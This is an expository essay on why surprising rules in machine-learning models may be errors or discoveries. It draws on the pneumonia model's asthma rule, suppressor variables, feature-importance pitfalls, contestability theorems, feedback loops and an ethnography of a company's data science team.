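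AlphaGo won the game. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to an earlier version of the program and was now advising DeepMind, called move 37 beautiful, and it became the standard example of a machine's discovery. The win doesn't prove that the move was good, since a strong player can win despite a mistake. But Go has fixed rules and a definite winner, and anyone can have strong programs play thousands of games from the same position, some with move 37 and some with the usual alternatives, and compare the wins. A bad move in these games harms nobody. A hospital has none of these advantages when it tests a strange rule about asthma.

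In the fourth game, AlphaGo replied badly to an unexpected move by Lee, then made several moves that puzzled the commentators. These were mistakes, and AlphaGo lost. According to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, the program still estimated its chance of winning at about 70% when it made the first mistake, and the estimate collapsed only several moves later. Someone who had concluded from move 37 that AlphaGo's strange moves were deep would have been wrong three days later, and could not have relied on the program's estimate to recognise the mistakes in time.

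### Employees who installed their own browser

The economist Michael Housman studied why some call-centre workers stayed in their jobs longer than others. He expected job-hoppers to leave sooner, but people who had held five jobs in five years were no more likely to leave than those who had held one. According to an excerpt from Adam Grant's book *Originals* (2016), Housman then noticed that his data included the web browser each person had used to apply. He tested whether the browser mattered, expecting to find nothing, and was stunned by the result. People who used Firefox or Chrome stayed 15% longer than people who used Internet Explorer or Safari. They were also 19% less likely to miss work, and their customers were as satisfied after 90 days as the other group's were after 120.

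There was no black box here. The whole rule fits in a sentence, and the only question was why it held.

Grant, an organisational psychologist, told Sonal Chokshi in *How to Be Original and Make Big Ideas Happen* (2016) that he first thought people who chose Firefox or Chrome must be better with computers. He said Housman checked this and found no difference in typing speed or computer knowledge. Grant then settled on initiative as the explanation. Internet Explorer and Safari came with the computer, but people had to get Firefox or Chrome themselves, and someone who does that may also look for better ways to do a job.

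This explanation is plausible, but so was the one about computer skills, which failed the only test anyone gave it. Other explanations would also fit. Some applicants may have used library computers, on which they couldn't install anything, and people without their own computer may also have less reliable transport and so find it harder to keep a job. Housman's finding that the pattern was about the same on Macs and PCs doesn't rule this out.

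Selbst and Barocas note that Pauline Kim also considered pure coincidence, which seems unlikely. *People Who Use Firefox or Chrome Are Better Employees* (2015), an article by Joe Pinsker that Government Executive reprinted from the *Atlantic*, reports data on about 50,000 workers. If they split evenly between the two groups, and the standard deviation of their lengths of stay was about equal to the mean, luck alone would typically produce a gap of around 1%. A gap of 15% is far larger than luck would plausibly produce, even if Housman tried hundreds of variables. However, this calculation treats every worker as independent. If one large employer was a pleasant place to work and happened to recruit mostly Chrome users, thousands of people would have stayed longer for reasons unrelated to their own traits.

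People have become more confident about the reason over time without any obvious new evidence. In Pinsker's article, Housman said that the research had not identified a cause and offered a theory about "informed" consumers. A year later, Grant told Chokshi that the browser "turns out to be a signal" of a person who doesn't accept defaults. Scientific American's review of *Originals* presents the difference between the agents as Housman's conclusion. In an interview that Michigan Public (2016) published, Grant said that the study could predict a worker's performance from the browser alone, which is a strong claim to base on a difference between two averages.

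An employer could investigate this by comparing new applicants for the same job at the same site. It could also measure initiative another way and check whether the browser still predicted anything once initiative was known. Housman's company, Cornerstone OnDemand, sold recruitment software, so it was in a good position to try. But he told Pinsker that its clients did not consider browsers when hiring, because doing so would seem too intrusive. Since no decision depended on the answer, nobody had much reason to pay for the research.

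### Why famous cases cannot show how often each outcome occurs

These cases show that a surprising result can be an error or an insight, but an organisation cannot use them to judge which is more common. People repeat striking stories with clear endings, and a data scientist who quickly traces an odd rule to a blank field and fixes it will probably never write it up.

The people who tell these stories also have reasons for choosing them. Caruana and colleagues were presenting a readable kind of model, and the inventors of LIME were presenting LIME, so both needed an example of a model with an error their method could reveal. DeepMind was showing what its program could do. Counting the stories would therefore mostly measure what their tellers wanted to demonstrate, though this doesn't make the stories false.

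A better sample would be every surprise in a single model, including the dull ones. The pneumonia paper comes fairly close, because Caruana and colleagues go through many of their model's curves and point out what looks odd. By a rough count, they discuss eight oddities and firmly explain two. One is the asthma result. The other is a flat stretch in the heart-rate curve, which covers a range with no recorded patients, apparently because the data listed every normal heart rate as zero.

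The paper offers guesses about the other six surprises. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, perhaps because those patients got earlier and more aggressive care. The risk jumped at age 67, possibly because of retirement, and again at 86, where doctors may treat patients differently or the model may be wrong. It stopped rising after 85 and appeared to fall after 100, where there were very few patients. This is one model, and the paper shows only its more interesting parts. Still, when the paper came out, most of the surprises it reports had yet to be investigated to find out whether they were errors or discoveries.

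Even a complete record would lack the outcomes of correct rules that organisations rejected. A bank that adopts a strange rule that is wrong eventually notices, because borrowers default. But if it rejects a strange rule that was right, it never finds out that the people it turned away would have repaid, because it never lends to them.

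## What a clash between an explanation and intuition proves

When an explanation conflicts with what experts believe, sometimes neither the model nor the experts are wrong, though people tend to assume that one of them must be. A perfectly accurate model, short enough to write on one line, can still contain a rule that looks absurd to people who know the subject well.

### A perfect model with an absurd rule

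Suppose a company sells bookkeeping software to shops and wants to predict which shops will renew. Each shop's renewal score, $Y$, equals its engagement, $E$, because shops that find the software useful renew. The company cannot measure engagement directly. It can measure usage, $U$, but usage also rises when a shop is busy. A shop that sells Christmas decorations logs in constantly in December, whatever its owner thinks of the software. Call this seasonal traffic $S$, and suppose the company can work it out from the type of shop. Engagement and seasonal traffic are independent, and each has variance 1.

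$$Y=E,\qquad U=E+S,\qquad\text{so}\qquad Y=U-S$$

The best model therefore subtracts seasonal traffic from usage, and it is never wrong. A shop with a usage of 3, of which 2 is seasonal, gets a score of 1.

An analyst who reads this model will see that seasonal traffic has a weight of −1, so a busier season lowers a shop's predicted renewal. That seems odd, and when he checks the records he finds that seasonal traffic has no correlation with renewal at all. He might conclude that the rule is an artefact and delete the feature. The best prediction from usage alone is $U/2$, and the share of the variation in renewal that it explains is

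$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y,U)^2}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)\,\operatorname{Var}(U)}=\frac{1^2}{1\times 2}=50\%$$

compared with 100% before. A colleague might make the opposite mistake, announce that busy seasons put customers off, and offer discounts to shops that sell Christmas decorations. In fact the model subtracts seasonal traffic only because usage contains it, and the resulting predictions have nothing to do with the season.

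Statisticians call a feature like this a suppressor variable. It is unrelated to the outcome but improves predictions by removing noise from another feature. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, cite work on suppressors from as early as 1941 and note that the definitions partly contradict one another. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, use essentially the same example with different letters, and think it casts doubt on the notion of a model "using" a feature. They also give a medical example in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model would still need the patient's age to correct for that rise.

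Martin and Haufe give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test, against the doctor's instructions. In their simplified formula, the reading is 85, plus 0.4 for every gram of carbohydrate, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. A reading of 125 on an empty stomach points strongly to diabetes, but after 100 grams of carbohydrate it is what a healthy patient would have. Shapley values computed from such data show carbohydrates lowering the chance of diabetes, as if eating a large breakfast protected against the disease.

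A doctor who thinks this is absurd is right that breakfast does not prevent diabetes. The model's rule is also correct, because among patients with the same glucose reading, those who ate more are less likely to be ill. The rule seems absurd because the doctor is thinking about patients in general.

### Why explanation methods do not flag suppressors

According to Haufe and colleagues, LIME, counterfactuals, the common versions of SHAP and shuffling one feature at a time can all give credit to suppressors. In the renewal model, shuffling seasonal traffic among the shops produces errors with a variance of 2. This is twice the variance of renewal itself, so the company would do better to give every shop the average score. Shuffling usage produces errors with a variance of 4. A feature importance list based on these numbers would give seasonal traffic a third of the total, even though it has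 no connection with renewal.

This list would be faithful, since the model depends on the feature. Researchers often test faithfulness by removing a supposedly important feature and checking whether accuracy falls, and Haufe and colleagues point out that suppressors pass this test.

Choosing an interpretable model doesn't solve the problem either, since the renewal model is already one line long. Haufe and colleagues report that people similarly misread the kind of readable model that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia, though they concede that a simpler model leaves people with fewer features to investigate.

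The confusion can matter a lot when the feature is sensitive. If a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex, it may be discriminating, or it may be removing the influence of sex from another feature, such as a test on which men and women score differently for reasons unrelated to the job. Similarly, an image classifier might rely on a watermark because the watermark indicates the answer, in which case the classifier will fail on pictures without one. Or it might only be correcting for the watermark's interference, in which case it may work well on pictures without one. *Feature salience* (2026) concludes that attribution methods alone cannot tell these two cases apart. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) reaches the same conclusion about suppressors and confounders, which are hidden or visible causes that affect both a feature and the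 outcome.

Martin and Haufe propose a version of Shapley values that uses a diagram of what causes what. When it measures the importance of carbohydrates, it treats glucose as if someone had set it by hand, so breakfast no longer explains the reading. Carbohydrates then get zero importance, which fits what doctors believe. But somebody has to draw the diagram first, and Martin and Haufe stress that data alone generally cannot supply it. The corrected value also describes diabetes rather than the model, so a developer who dropped carbohydrates because of it would make the model's predictions worse.

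### Equally accurate models that rank features differently

The renewal model needed its strange rule, because no other weights on those two features would have predicted perfectly. In other cases a strange rule is accidental, and a model without it could be just as good.

Suppose the software company also records how often each shop logs in, $L$, and how many minutes it spends, $M$, on scales where the two are almost always equal. Then the following formulas make nearly identical predictions:

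$$L,\qquad M,\qquad \tfrac{1}{2}L+\tfrac{1}{2}M,\qquad 3L-2M$$

Minutes have no effect on the prediction in the first formula and fully determine it in the second. In the last, more minutes make a shop less likely to renew. An analyst would certainly ask why, but nothing about the customers explains it. The training algorithm may have produced that formula because of a small quirk in the data or an arbitrary setting such as the random seed.

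Many different models can be equally accurate. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) predicts that adding near-copies of useful features will probably enlarge the set of equally accurate models. Companies collect many overlapping measurements of the same customers, so they should often expect a large set. This could be why the analyst in June 2017 could not find his feature in the top ten, since another feature with the same information might have taken its place.

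In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) generated 81 datasets from rules they had written, trained accurate models on them, and compared the explanations from SHAP and LIME with the true rules. The explanations were often reasonable on average, but some were badly wrong about which features mattered or the direction of their effects, even when the model predicted well. Correlation between features was the main cause of these errors. Nonlinear effects and interactions, which people usually blame for making models hard to understand, had little practical impact.

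Wang and colleagues also reviewed 181 business studies that used SHAP or LIME, and judged that 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about the world and not only about the model. For example, a study might conclude from a feature's large SHAP values that the feature drives customers away. Even in leading journals, the rate was 16.1%.

One remedy is to train many equally accurate models and see whether their explanations agree. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) describes methods that report the range of a feature's importance across such models. In the example above, minutes would range from having no importance to having all of it, which is too wide a range to build a theory on. Wang and colleagues found that agreement between explanations was a good sign that they matched the true rules, particularly for the ranking of features.

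However, they calculated every outcome from the features, so their datasets could not contain a suppressor like seasonal traffic. Every accurate model of renewal based on usage and season will subtract seasonal traffic. The pneumonia models also agreed about asthma. Agreement between models makes it less likely that a rule is an accident of training, but people still have to find out what the rule means.

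### When a surprise is good evidence of an error

It can still be reasonable to distrust a strange result. If 90% of the surprising patterns in a company's models are artefacts, someone who assumes that every surprising pattern is wrong will be right nine times out of ten without examining any of them.

The company can improve on this by testing the patterns. If $\pi$ is the share of surprising patterns that are real, $s$ the share of real patterns that pass the test and $a$ the share of artefacts that pass, then Bayes' rule gives

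$$P(\text{real}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)a}$$

The table uses invented numbers for 1,000 surprising patterns.

| | Test data are free of the flaw | Test data share the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real patterns that pass, out of 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Artefacts that pass, out of 900 | 45 (5%) | 540 (60%) |
| Chance that a pattern that passed is real | 80 / 125 = 64% | 80 / 620 = 13% |

If a pattern that was probably wrong passes a good test, it is now probably right. Passing a test on flawed data barely changes how likely the pattern is to be right, but management would read that it "passed validation" in either case. Held-out tests often have this flaw because their data usually come from the same source as the training data, as with the pneumonia patients.

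Nobody knows what share of surprising patterns are real, and it surely varies between companies. But the quality of the test can matter more than this share. If 30% of the patterns were real instead of 10%, a pass on the flawed data would still raise the probability that a pattern is real only from 30% to 36%. A company might therefore do better to get data from another source than to argue about whether its experts are too sceptical.

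Analysts have a rule of thumb for such cases, called Twyman's law after the market researcher Tony Twyman, that "any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong". The reasoning is that large errors are more common than large changes in whatever the analyst is measuring. If the recorded number of users doubles overnight, for example, the cause is more likely to be a fault in the logging software than a rush of new users.

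Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022) apply the law to a published experiment on two versions of a web page in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*. Three of 82 visitors to the old page did what the company wanted, compared with 12 of 75 visitors to the new one, an improvement of 337%. The p-value was 0.009, so a difference at least this large would be very unlikely if the pages were equally good. But the researchers had taken part in tens of thousands of such experiments and had never seen an improvement nearly this large. With so few visitors, the experiment had only about a 3% chance of detecting a realistic improvement. Even if a third of all new ideas worked, the highest rate they had found at any company, Bayes' rule would give a 63% chance that the result was a false positive.

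In a similar case, a marketing study based on 919 visits reported that rounding the corners of buttons and other elements on a web page raised clicks by 55%. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, repeated the comparison on three websites with about two to three million users each, and found increases of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them statistically significant. They also describe an experiment at the Wikimedia Foundation in which rounded corners on a donation box seemed to cut the response by 15%. The staff thought this was implausibly large and asked a statistician, who noticed that the two groups were not the intended sizes. A bug had corrupted either the assignment of visitors or the records of it.

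Surprise led the staff at Wikimedia to look for a fault, and they found one. They had good reason to be surprised, since changes like this rarely have effects of more than a few per cent. Someone looking at the residence rule has no such record. She may never have seen anyone test a rule about moving house, and her surprise may reflect only what she learned from colleagues. Twyman's law is a good reason to check a strange rule before using it, but a weak reason to reject one unchecked, especially if the organisation bought the model hoping to learn something new.

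### What a correct intuition establishes about one decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) prove in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that a conflict between an explanation and an expert's intuition does not generally imply that the decision is wrong, even if the intuition is definitely correct.

They consider a person who wants a bank to reverse its refusal to lend. Someone with features $x$ has a true probability $p(x)$ of repaying, which the model estimates as $\hat p(x)$. The bank lends if the estimate is above some threshold. A decision counts as wrong here if the bank would have decided differently using the true probability. This standard takes the bank's threshold and choice of features as given. Under it, a refusal can be correct even if the applicant would have repaid, because some people with a low probability of repaying still do.

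Freiesleben and colleagues then take three kinds of intuition and match each with an explanation method that could reveal a conflict.

Continuity is the intuition that two people with very similar features should get the same decision. A counterfactual can conflict with this intuition by showing that a tiny change would have reversed the outcome. Freiesleben and colleagues found such a case when they trained a large decision tree on 1,000 German credit records. The tree rejected an applicant who had asked for 1,344, but would have accepted the same person had they asked for 1,382. The tree was right 68% of the time, which is worse than approving everyone, since 70% of the applicants were good risks. Their Theorem 1 states that if the two cases deserve the same decision, the model is wrong about at least one real or possible applicant whose features lie within a chosen distance of the original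 applicant's. This is because the model decides the two cases differently, so one of its decisions must be wrong, though this doesn't show which one.

**Monotonicity** means that if two people differ only in a favourable feature, the one with more of it should get at least as good an estimate. LIME conflicts with this when it gives a feature a weight with the wrong sign. For the same German applicant, it gave the size of the loan a positive weight, which implies that asking for more money makes someone a better risk. By Theorem 2, the model's estimate must then be wrong for some nearby case, provided that LIME varies the features independently and that its formula's average squared error against the model is smaller than the variance the suspicious feature contributes to the formula. This result is weaker than Theorem 1 because an estimate can be wrong without changing any decision. If the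 bank lends to anyone with an estimate above 50%, a reliable borrower gets the loan whether the model's estimate is 80% or 90%.

**Reasons.** Some facts are sufficient for a decision. For example, an expert might hold that the bank should accept anyone with large savings. The matching method is Anchors, which the inventors of LIME published in 2018. It looks for conditions under which the model almost always gives the same decision for cases near the one being explained. Suppose it finds that the model refuses 95% of nearby applicants who want a long loan. If 10% of all nearby applicants want a long loan and have large savings, the model must refuse some applicants whom the expert's rule would accept, because at most 5% of nearby applicants can be exceptions to the anchor. Theorem 3 generalises this argument, and again proves only that the model makes a wrong decision somewhere nearby.

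Despite Theorem 3, a correct and sufficient reason can show that a decision was wrong, but only for people who meet the reason's conditions. If the expert's rule is correct and the applicant herself has large savings, the refusal was wrong, and she doesn't need Anchors to prove it. In Freiesleben and colleagues' example of a decision that is correct despite a conflict between explanation and intuition, the rule does not cover the person. In practice, however, few such rules hold without exception. For example, large debts can outweigh a high salary.

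### A refusal that is correct despite the conflict

One of their counterexamples shows how the argument from continuity fails. Every applicant has a single feature, $x$, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true probability of repayment is equal to it, so $p(x)=x$. The bank lends to people whose probability is above 0.5. It should therefore accept everyone above 0.5 and refuse everyone below. But its model uses the wrong formula:

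$$\hat p(x)=\begin{cases}2x & \text{if } x<0.5\\ 2-2x & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The estimate rises to 1 in the middle and falls again, so the bank accepts people between 0.25 and 0.75 and refuses everyone else.

An applicant whose true probability of repaying is 0.20 gets a score of 0.40 from the model, and the bank refuses her a loan. The counterfactual explanation is that at 0.26 she would have scored 0.52 and got the loan. She can fairly complain that 0.20 and 0.26 are nearly the same and deserve the same decision. But the bank should refuse in both cases because both probabilities are too low, so the model's error leads to the wrong decision at 0.26, not at 0.20.

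The same model also produces the opposite case. An applicant at 0.80 gets an estimate of 0.40 and is refused. At 0.74 she would have got 0.52 and a loan. The estimates and the size of the change are the same as the first applicant's, but this time the bank should have lent at both values. Neither applicant could tell from the two estimates and the principle of continuity whether her own refusal was wrong.

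The woman with 14 months at her address is in a similar position. Her estimated risk is 24%, and it would have been 15% if she had just moved in. If a longer stay is never a bad sign, at least one of these numbers is wrong. The bank may have overestimated her risk. Or it may have underestimated the risk of newcomers, in which case correcting the model would lead to more refusals and she would still not get a loan.

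### Refusals that depend on the choice of model

Freiesleben and colleagues think applicants need other kinds of evidence. Two straightforward kinds do not require an applicant to find anything strange about the model's rules. She can show that the bank has the wrong facts, for example that she has lived at her address for eight years and not 14 months, and that the correct value would have changed the decision. Or she can offer relevant facts that the model did not use.

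The third kind is predictive multiplicity, which occurs when equally accurate models give different decisions for the same person. Suppose the bank repeats its whole training procedure 100 times, changing only choices that it has no strong reason to prefer, such as the random seed. For one applicant, 70 of the resulting models lead to a refusal and 30 to a loan. If refusing her is correct, 30 of the models are wrong about her. If lending is correct, 70 are. So a model picked at random from this procedure has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her, whatever the truth is. In general,

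$$P(\hat d\neq d)\;\ge\;\min\{P(\hat d=1),\,P(\hat d=0)\}$$

where $\hat d$ is the model's decision, $d$ is the correct one, and the probabilities are over the models that the procedure might have produced. The bound assumes that the bank has recorded her features correctly. With only a few models, the estimate of the bound tends to come out too low.

This seems like a fair reason to reconsider a refusal, since the applicant might have got the loan if a random number had been different. But the 30% describes the procedure before anyone knows which model the bank will use, not the probability that this refusal is wrong. If refusing her is correct, the bank happened to pick one of the 70 models that got it right.

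Agreement among the models does not guarantee that they are right either. If all 100 models refuse her, the bound is zero, which means only that she might have been treated correctly. A flaw in the data will often lead every model to the same mistake. Predictive multiplicity is therefore useful for revealing decisions that depend on arbitrary choices, but it would not have detected the danger in the asthma rule.

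### Judging a whole model

These theorems concern people who want to reverse decisions about themselves. An organisation usually has to decide whether to use a model or keep one of its rules, so errors about other people are relevant too. But the theorems prove that an error exists without giving its size. In the counterexample, the bank makes the wrong decision for half of all applicants. A different model could be right about everyone except applicants between 0.25 and 0.27, to whom it wrongly recommends lending. The applicant at 0.20 could then receive the same counterfactual and make the same complaint, although only 2% of decisions would be wrong. As Freiesleben and colleagues say, most models are wrong somewhere, so learning that this one is too may not change anybody's mind.

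An organisation can find out more than an applicant can. It can count how many customers fall in the suspicious region, look up what happened to those it accepted, and work out what the mistakes cost. A conflict between an explanation and a sound intuition helps by narrowing down where to look.

All three theorems also assume that the intuition is correct, but when a rule is counter-intuitive, people usually disagree about whether it is. Even an expert can get it wrong by applying a true belief to the wrong comparison. The analyst at the software company correctly believes that busy seasons do not make shops less likely to renew. But the principle of monotonicity applies to shops that have the same usage and differ only in seasonal traffic, and among those, the shop with the busier season is less likely to renew. If he persuaded the developers to forbid the model from counting seasonal traffic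 against a shop, the best model they could build would give seasonal traffic a weight of zero and would again explain only half of the variation in renewal.

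## An ethnography of a company's data science team

Passi and Jackson reported in November 2018 that organisations sometimes take an unfamiliar result for an error and sometimes for a discovery. They used Selbst and Barocas's argument to interpret what they had seen inside one company.

From June to November 2017, Samir Passi worked on the data science team of a company that he and Jackson call DeepNetwork, a pseudonym. He told the people he dealt with that he was also studying them. The company owned more than 100 businesses, and the team of about ten people built models for them. The fieldwork produced more than 50 interviews, 400 pages of notes and 100 photographs. Research like this can show how people argue about a model in a real meeting, but it cannot measure how common any reaction is.

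The paper describes two projects in detail. One was for DeltaTribe, which sells online customer-management services to dentists, vets, car dealers and others. The other was for AutoServe, which finds customers for car lenders. These names and all the employees' names are also invented.

### Two models that were right 20% and 30% of the time

When Passi arrived, two data scientists had already built rival models to predict which of DeltaTribe's customers would cancel. David used two years of monthly records of each customer's subscriptions and settings. Max used records of what customers did on the platform, but each day's data overwrote the previous day's. David's model was about 20% accurate and Max's about 30%.

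A footnote defines accuracy as the share of customers flagged as likely to cancel who do cancel, which statisticians call precision. By this measure, a model can score below 50% and still do much better than chance. Suppose DeltaTribe has 10,000 customers and 500 of them will cancel. A model flags 1,000 customers, of whom 300 cancel. Its precision is 30%, six times the 5% expected from picking customers at random. It is also right about 9,100 of the 10,000 customers, so by the ordinary definition it is 91% accurate. That figure is no more helpful, because a model that never flagged anyone would score 95%.

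Parth, a business analyst at DeltaTribe, had hoped for 80% or 90% and said his expectations were "shattered". He may have had the ordinary definition in mind. DeltaTribe's chief technology officer, Jasper, mostly wanted to avoid missing anyone. He said a list of 2,700 customers a month would be "gold" if it contained all 500 who might leave. Such a list would have a precision of 18.5%, slightly below that of David's model. But Passi and Jackson do not report what share of departing customers either model flagged, so readers cannot tell whether Jasper should have been pleased.

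The data science team stopped emphasising the accuracy figure and replaced the yes-or-no labels with a list that ranked customers by their probability of cancelling. Martin, the director of data science, said openly that he wanted to draw attention away from the 30% and towards the customers at the top of the list.

### What the analysts took from the feature list

At the meeting on 9 June 2017, Parth and his colleague Charles called the results useful within minutes of seeing them. Accuracy came up only once in an hour, and nobody looked at an individual customer's account. According to Passi and Jackson, the analysts based their opinion solely on the feature importance list.

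The features that mattered most included whether a customer had switched on email and voice, and how much they used the service. Martin asked whether the results matched the analysts' "gut feeling". Charles said they definitely did, because DeltaTribe already focused on these things.

This match is weak evidence that the model was good. Almost any model of cancellations, even a poor one, will show a difference between heavy users and people who never log in. The list also didn't show whether each feature raised or lowered the predicted chance of cancellation. Daniel, the data science team's project manager, supplied the direction himself when he suggested that customers who engage with the platform tend to stay.

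The analysts did not think they understood the models either. Charles said the probabilities helped DeltaTribe decide which customers to contact but not why, and Parth wanted to know more about how the models worked so he could tell what a score meant. Still, by the end of the meeting they had agreed to a pilot test to see whether acting on the predictions reduced cancellations, though Passi and Jackson do not report the result.

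Parth asked about the feature missing from the top ten, and Daniel gave him two answers. One was that models use "a lot of complex math" and can find things that people do not know. That answer would fit any surprising result, so it does not help the analysts understand this one. The other was that DeltaTribe might already be acting on the feature, which would have lowered its importance.

Jasper was the executive who cared more about the main factors and the process than about the exact algorithm. He did not automatically distrust counter-intuitive results, but he wanted to see that "science was allowed to take its proper course". Checking the process is a reasonable way for an executive to catch careless work, but it would not have caught the asthma rule in the pneumonia model, which did not come from carelessness by the researchers.

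### Whether acting on a feature makes it less important

The effect Daniel describes in his second answer can happen. Passi and Jackson do not name the missing feature, so suppose it was whether a customer had recently complained. Of customers who complain, 40% cancel, compared with 10% of the rest. DeltaTribe starts phoning everyone who complains, and now only 25% of them cancel. The gap has fallen from 30 percentage points to 15, so a model trained on the new data will rely less on complaints. The new data do not show that customers who complain would cancel as often as before if the calls stopped.

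*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem in medicine. A risk score might show that patients on a certain drug are more likely to need emergency admission, so doctors take them off it. If researchers then fit a new score to the original prescriptions and the later admissions, it will underestimate the drug's danger. Similarly, a successful vaccination campaign can make influenza look so mild that vaccination seems unnecessary.

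But the argument holds only if the company's action succeeds and the data record the feature as it was before the action. Some actions have the opposite effect. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, imagine a hospital that reserves a scarce life-support machine for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives certain transplant patients a 9% chance, so they don't get the machine and they die. When the hospital retrains the model, it gives such patients no chance. Something similar could happen at DeltaTribe if staff assumed that customers who complained would leave anyway, and so stopped helping them. Complaints would then become more important to the model's predictions.

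Daniel also predicted that the features at the top of the list would lose importance once DeltaTribe acted on them. A model in Hardt (2026), *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives an idea of how far this might go. Let $s$ be the extra risk that complaints would carry if nobody responded to them, and $f_t$ the extra risk that the model predicts after $t$ rounds of retraining. The company responds to each prediction, which changes the outcome by $\beta$ for every point predicted. The next model therefore learns

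$$f_{t+1}=s+\beta f_t$$

If $s$ is 30 points and the company's efforts remove half a point for every point predicted, then $\beta=-0.5$. The first model predicts 30 points, and the next three predict 15, 22.5 and 18.75. The predictions settle at $s/(1-\beta)$, which is 20, so complaints lose a third of their apparent effect but still matter. If the company's efforts removed a full point for every point predicted, the predictions would alternate between 30 and 0 forever. Each time the model showed no extra risk, the company would stop phoning, and the cancellations would come back. Liley and colleagues prove that such oscillation can also occur in a more general setting.

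A feature that loses a third of its effect could drop out of the top ten, so Daniel may have been right about Parth's feature. But his answer is hard to reconcile with what Charles had said, which was that he was pleased the top features were ones DeltaTribe already focused on. If focusing on a feature lowers its importance, those features should not have been at the top. Perhaps DeltaTribe's efforts on them were not working, in which case the list was bad news, or perhaps the features would have ranked even higher without those efforts. Passi and Jackson do not record anyone raising this problem.

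An analyst who accepts both remarks can defend the model whatever list of features it produces. The analyst can say that the model has confirmed what the business knows if a feature the business cares about is near the top, or that the business has dealt with the feature if it is missing.

If Parth's feature was among the subscriptions and settings, the company could have checked Daniel's explanation, because the team had 24 monthly datasets that included the feature. They could have trained the same model on earlier and later months and seen whether the feature became less important after DeltaTribe began acting on it. A drop at that point would have supported Daniel's explanation, although it could also have happened because the customers changed or another feature started to carry the same information.

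A randomised test would be more convincing. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose finding out whether predictions change outcomes by assigning the predictions at random and comparing the results. DeltaTribe could do much the same with its phone calls. It would randomly divide the customers who complain into two groups and phone only one group. If $p$ is the share of all these customers who cancel, and $d$ is the difference between the two groups' shares, the minimum number of customers in each group is

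$$N=3.84\times\frac{2p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

where 3.84 is the usual threshold for statistical significance in a chi-squared test. If phoning reduces cancellations from 40% to 25%, 75 customers in each group are enough. If it reduces them only to 38%, each group needs about 4,600. Even these numbers would detect a real difference only about half the time, so a careful company would want roughly twice as many. DeltaTribe had thousands of customers in total, and could therefore have detected a large effect but probably not a small one.

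The customers nobody phones form a hold-out set. Liley and colleagues suggest maintaining one routinely, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of such feedback effects, lists this among the ways to retrain a model without bias. A hold-out set would show the company how likely customers who complain are to leave when nobody responds, but the company would lose some customers who might have stayed if it had phoned them.

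### A car-loan model that the business team would not test

AutoServe sold lenders and car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. It wanted to predict which of these people, called leads, would get one. Few dealers told AutoServe whom they had approved, so the team set out to predict whether a lead's credit score was above 500 instead. Market research and "word-of-mouth business wisdom" suggested that people with scores above 500 usually got a loan. Even a model that predicted this perfectly could still be wrong about whether a dealer would lend.

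AutoServe had credit scores for only about 100,000 of its million leads, and only as ranges. Many leads fell in the range 476–525, which straddles the threshold. Max, who also worked on this project, could not tell which of these leads were above the threshold and which were below. He eventually deleted every lead in that range and reported an accuracy of 76%, again meaning precision.

Passi and Jackson describe this figure as better than a 50/50 chance, but it should be compared with the share of leads above 500. If 70% of the remaining leads were above 500, a model that flagged every lead would have a precision of 70%. Deleting the borderline cases is an even bigger problem. AutoServe needed the model for the 90% of leads whose scores it did not know, and it could not remove the borderline cases from those without knowing their scores. An executive who asked how the team had produced the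 result, as Jasper liked to do, might well have noticed this problem without understanding the model.

Max presented the model, a neural network, with slides about the technique and the numbers. Bart, a project manager at AutoServe, felt that the team was only asking whether he liked the numbers. "We didn't like the numbers," he said, and the formulas soon became overwhelming. The business team wanted to know why the model made particular decisions, but Max thought this was not very important. He compared the model to a child who learns to answer "hi" without anyone knowing how. The comparison is not very reassuring, because AutoServe had no quick way to check a prediction about a lead whose credit score it did not know, whereas anyone can hear whether a child has answered correctly.

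Martin hoped for "implicit trust" with "explicit verification". He could explain in lay terms what kind of algorithm the team had used and how they had tested it, but not why one customer scored 0.9 and another 0.84. He wanted AutoServe to accept the outputs provisionally and test them in a pilot, and he was willing to call the project a failure if the pilot went badly.

This proposal is sensible in many ways, since an organisation can measure whether predictions work without understanding them. But Martin was too pessimistic about explanation. LIME had been available for about a year and could have shown roughly which inputs accounted for the difference between the 0.9 and the 0.84. Passi and Jackson do not mention anyone trying it. Martin also asked the business team for more trust than a test requires. They did not need to believe that the outputs were correct, only that the possible benefit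 justified a test. The business team refused the pilot, and Max went back to work on the model.

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) tells more of the story. It uses different pseudonyms, but the quotations and dates show that it is the same project. With the borderline leads included, Max's models were at best slightly better than a coin flip. He added free data on incomes and house prices by postcode, but it did not help. The team decided not to buy better data because they could not tell in advance whether it would improve the models. The company halted the project about two months later.

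Nobody in this account blamed the missing explanation. Max blamed the data. AutoServe's business analyst thought that the business team might have expected "magic" and that the problem itself was too hard. He said that people with good credit are much alike, but bad credit has a thousand reasons, such as gambling or divorce, and most of them do not appear in the data.

### Unfamiliar results as mistakes and as discoveries

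Passi and Jackson conclude from cases like these that people in organisations struggle with models partly because the models are black boxes and partly because the results are counter-intuitive. They write that models can remain foreign to people "even when opened and made tractable", and that some people sometimes mistake this foreignness for incorrectness, while on other occasions people welcome it as a discovery.

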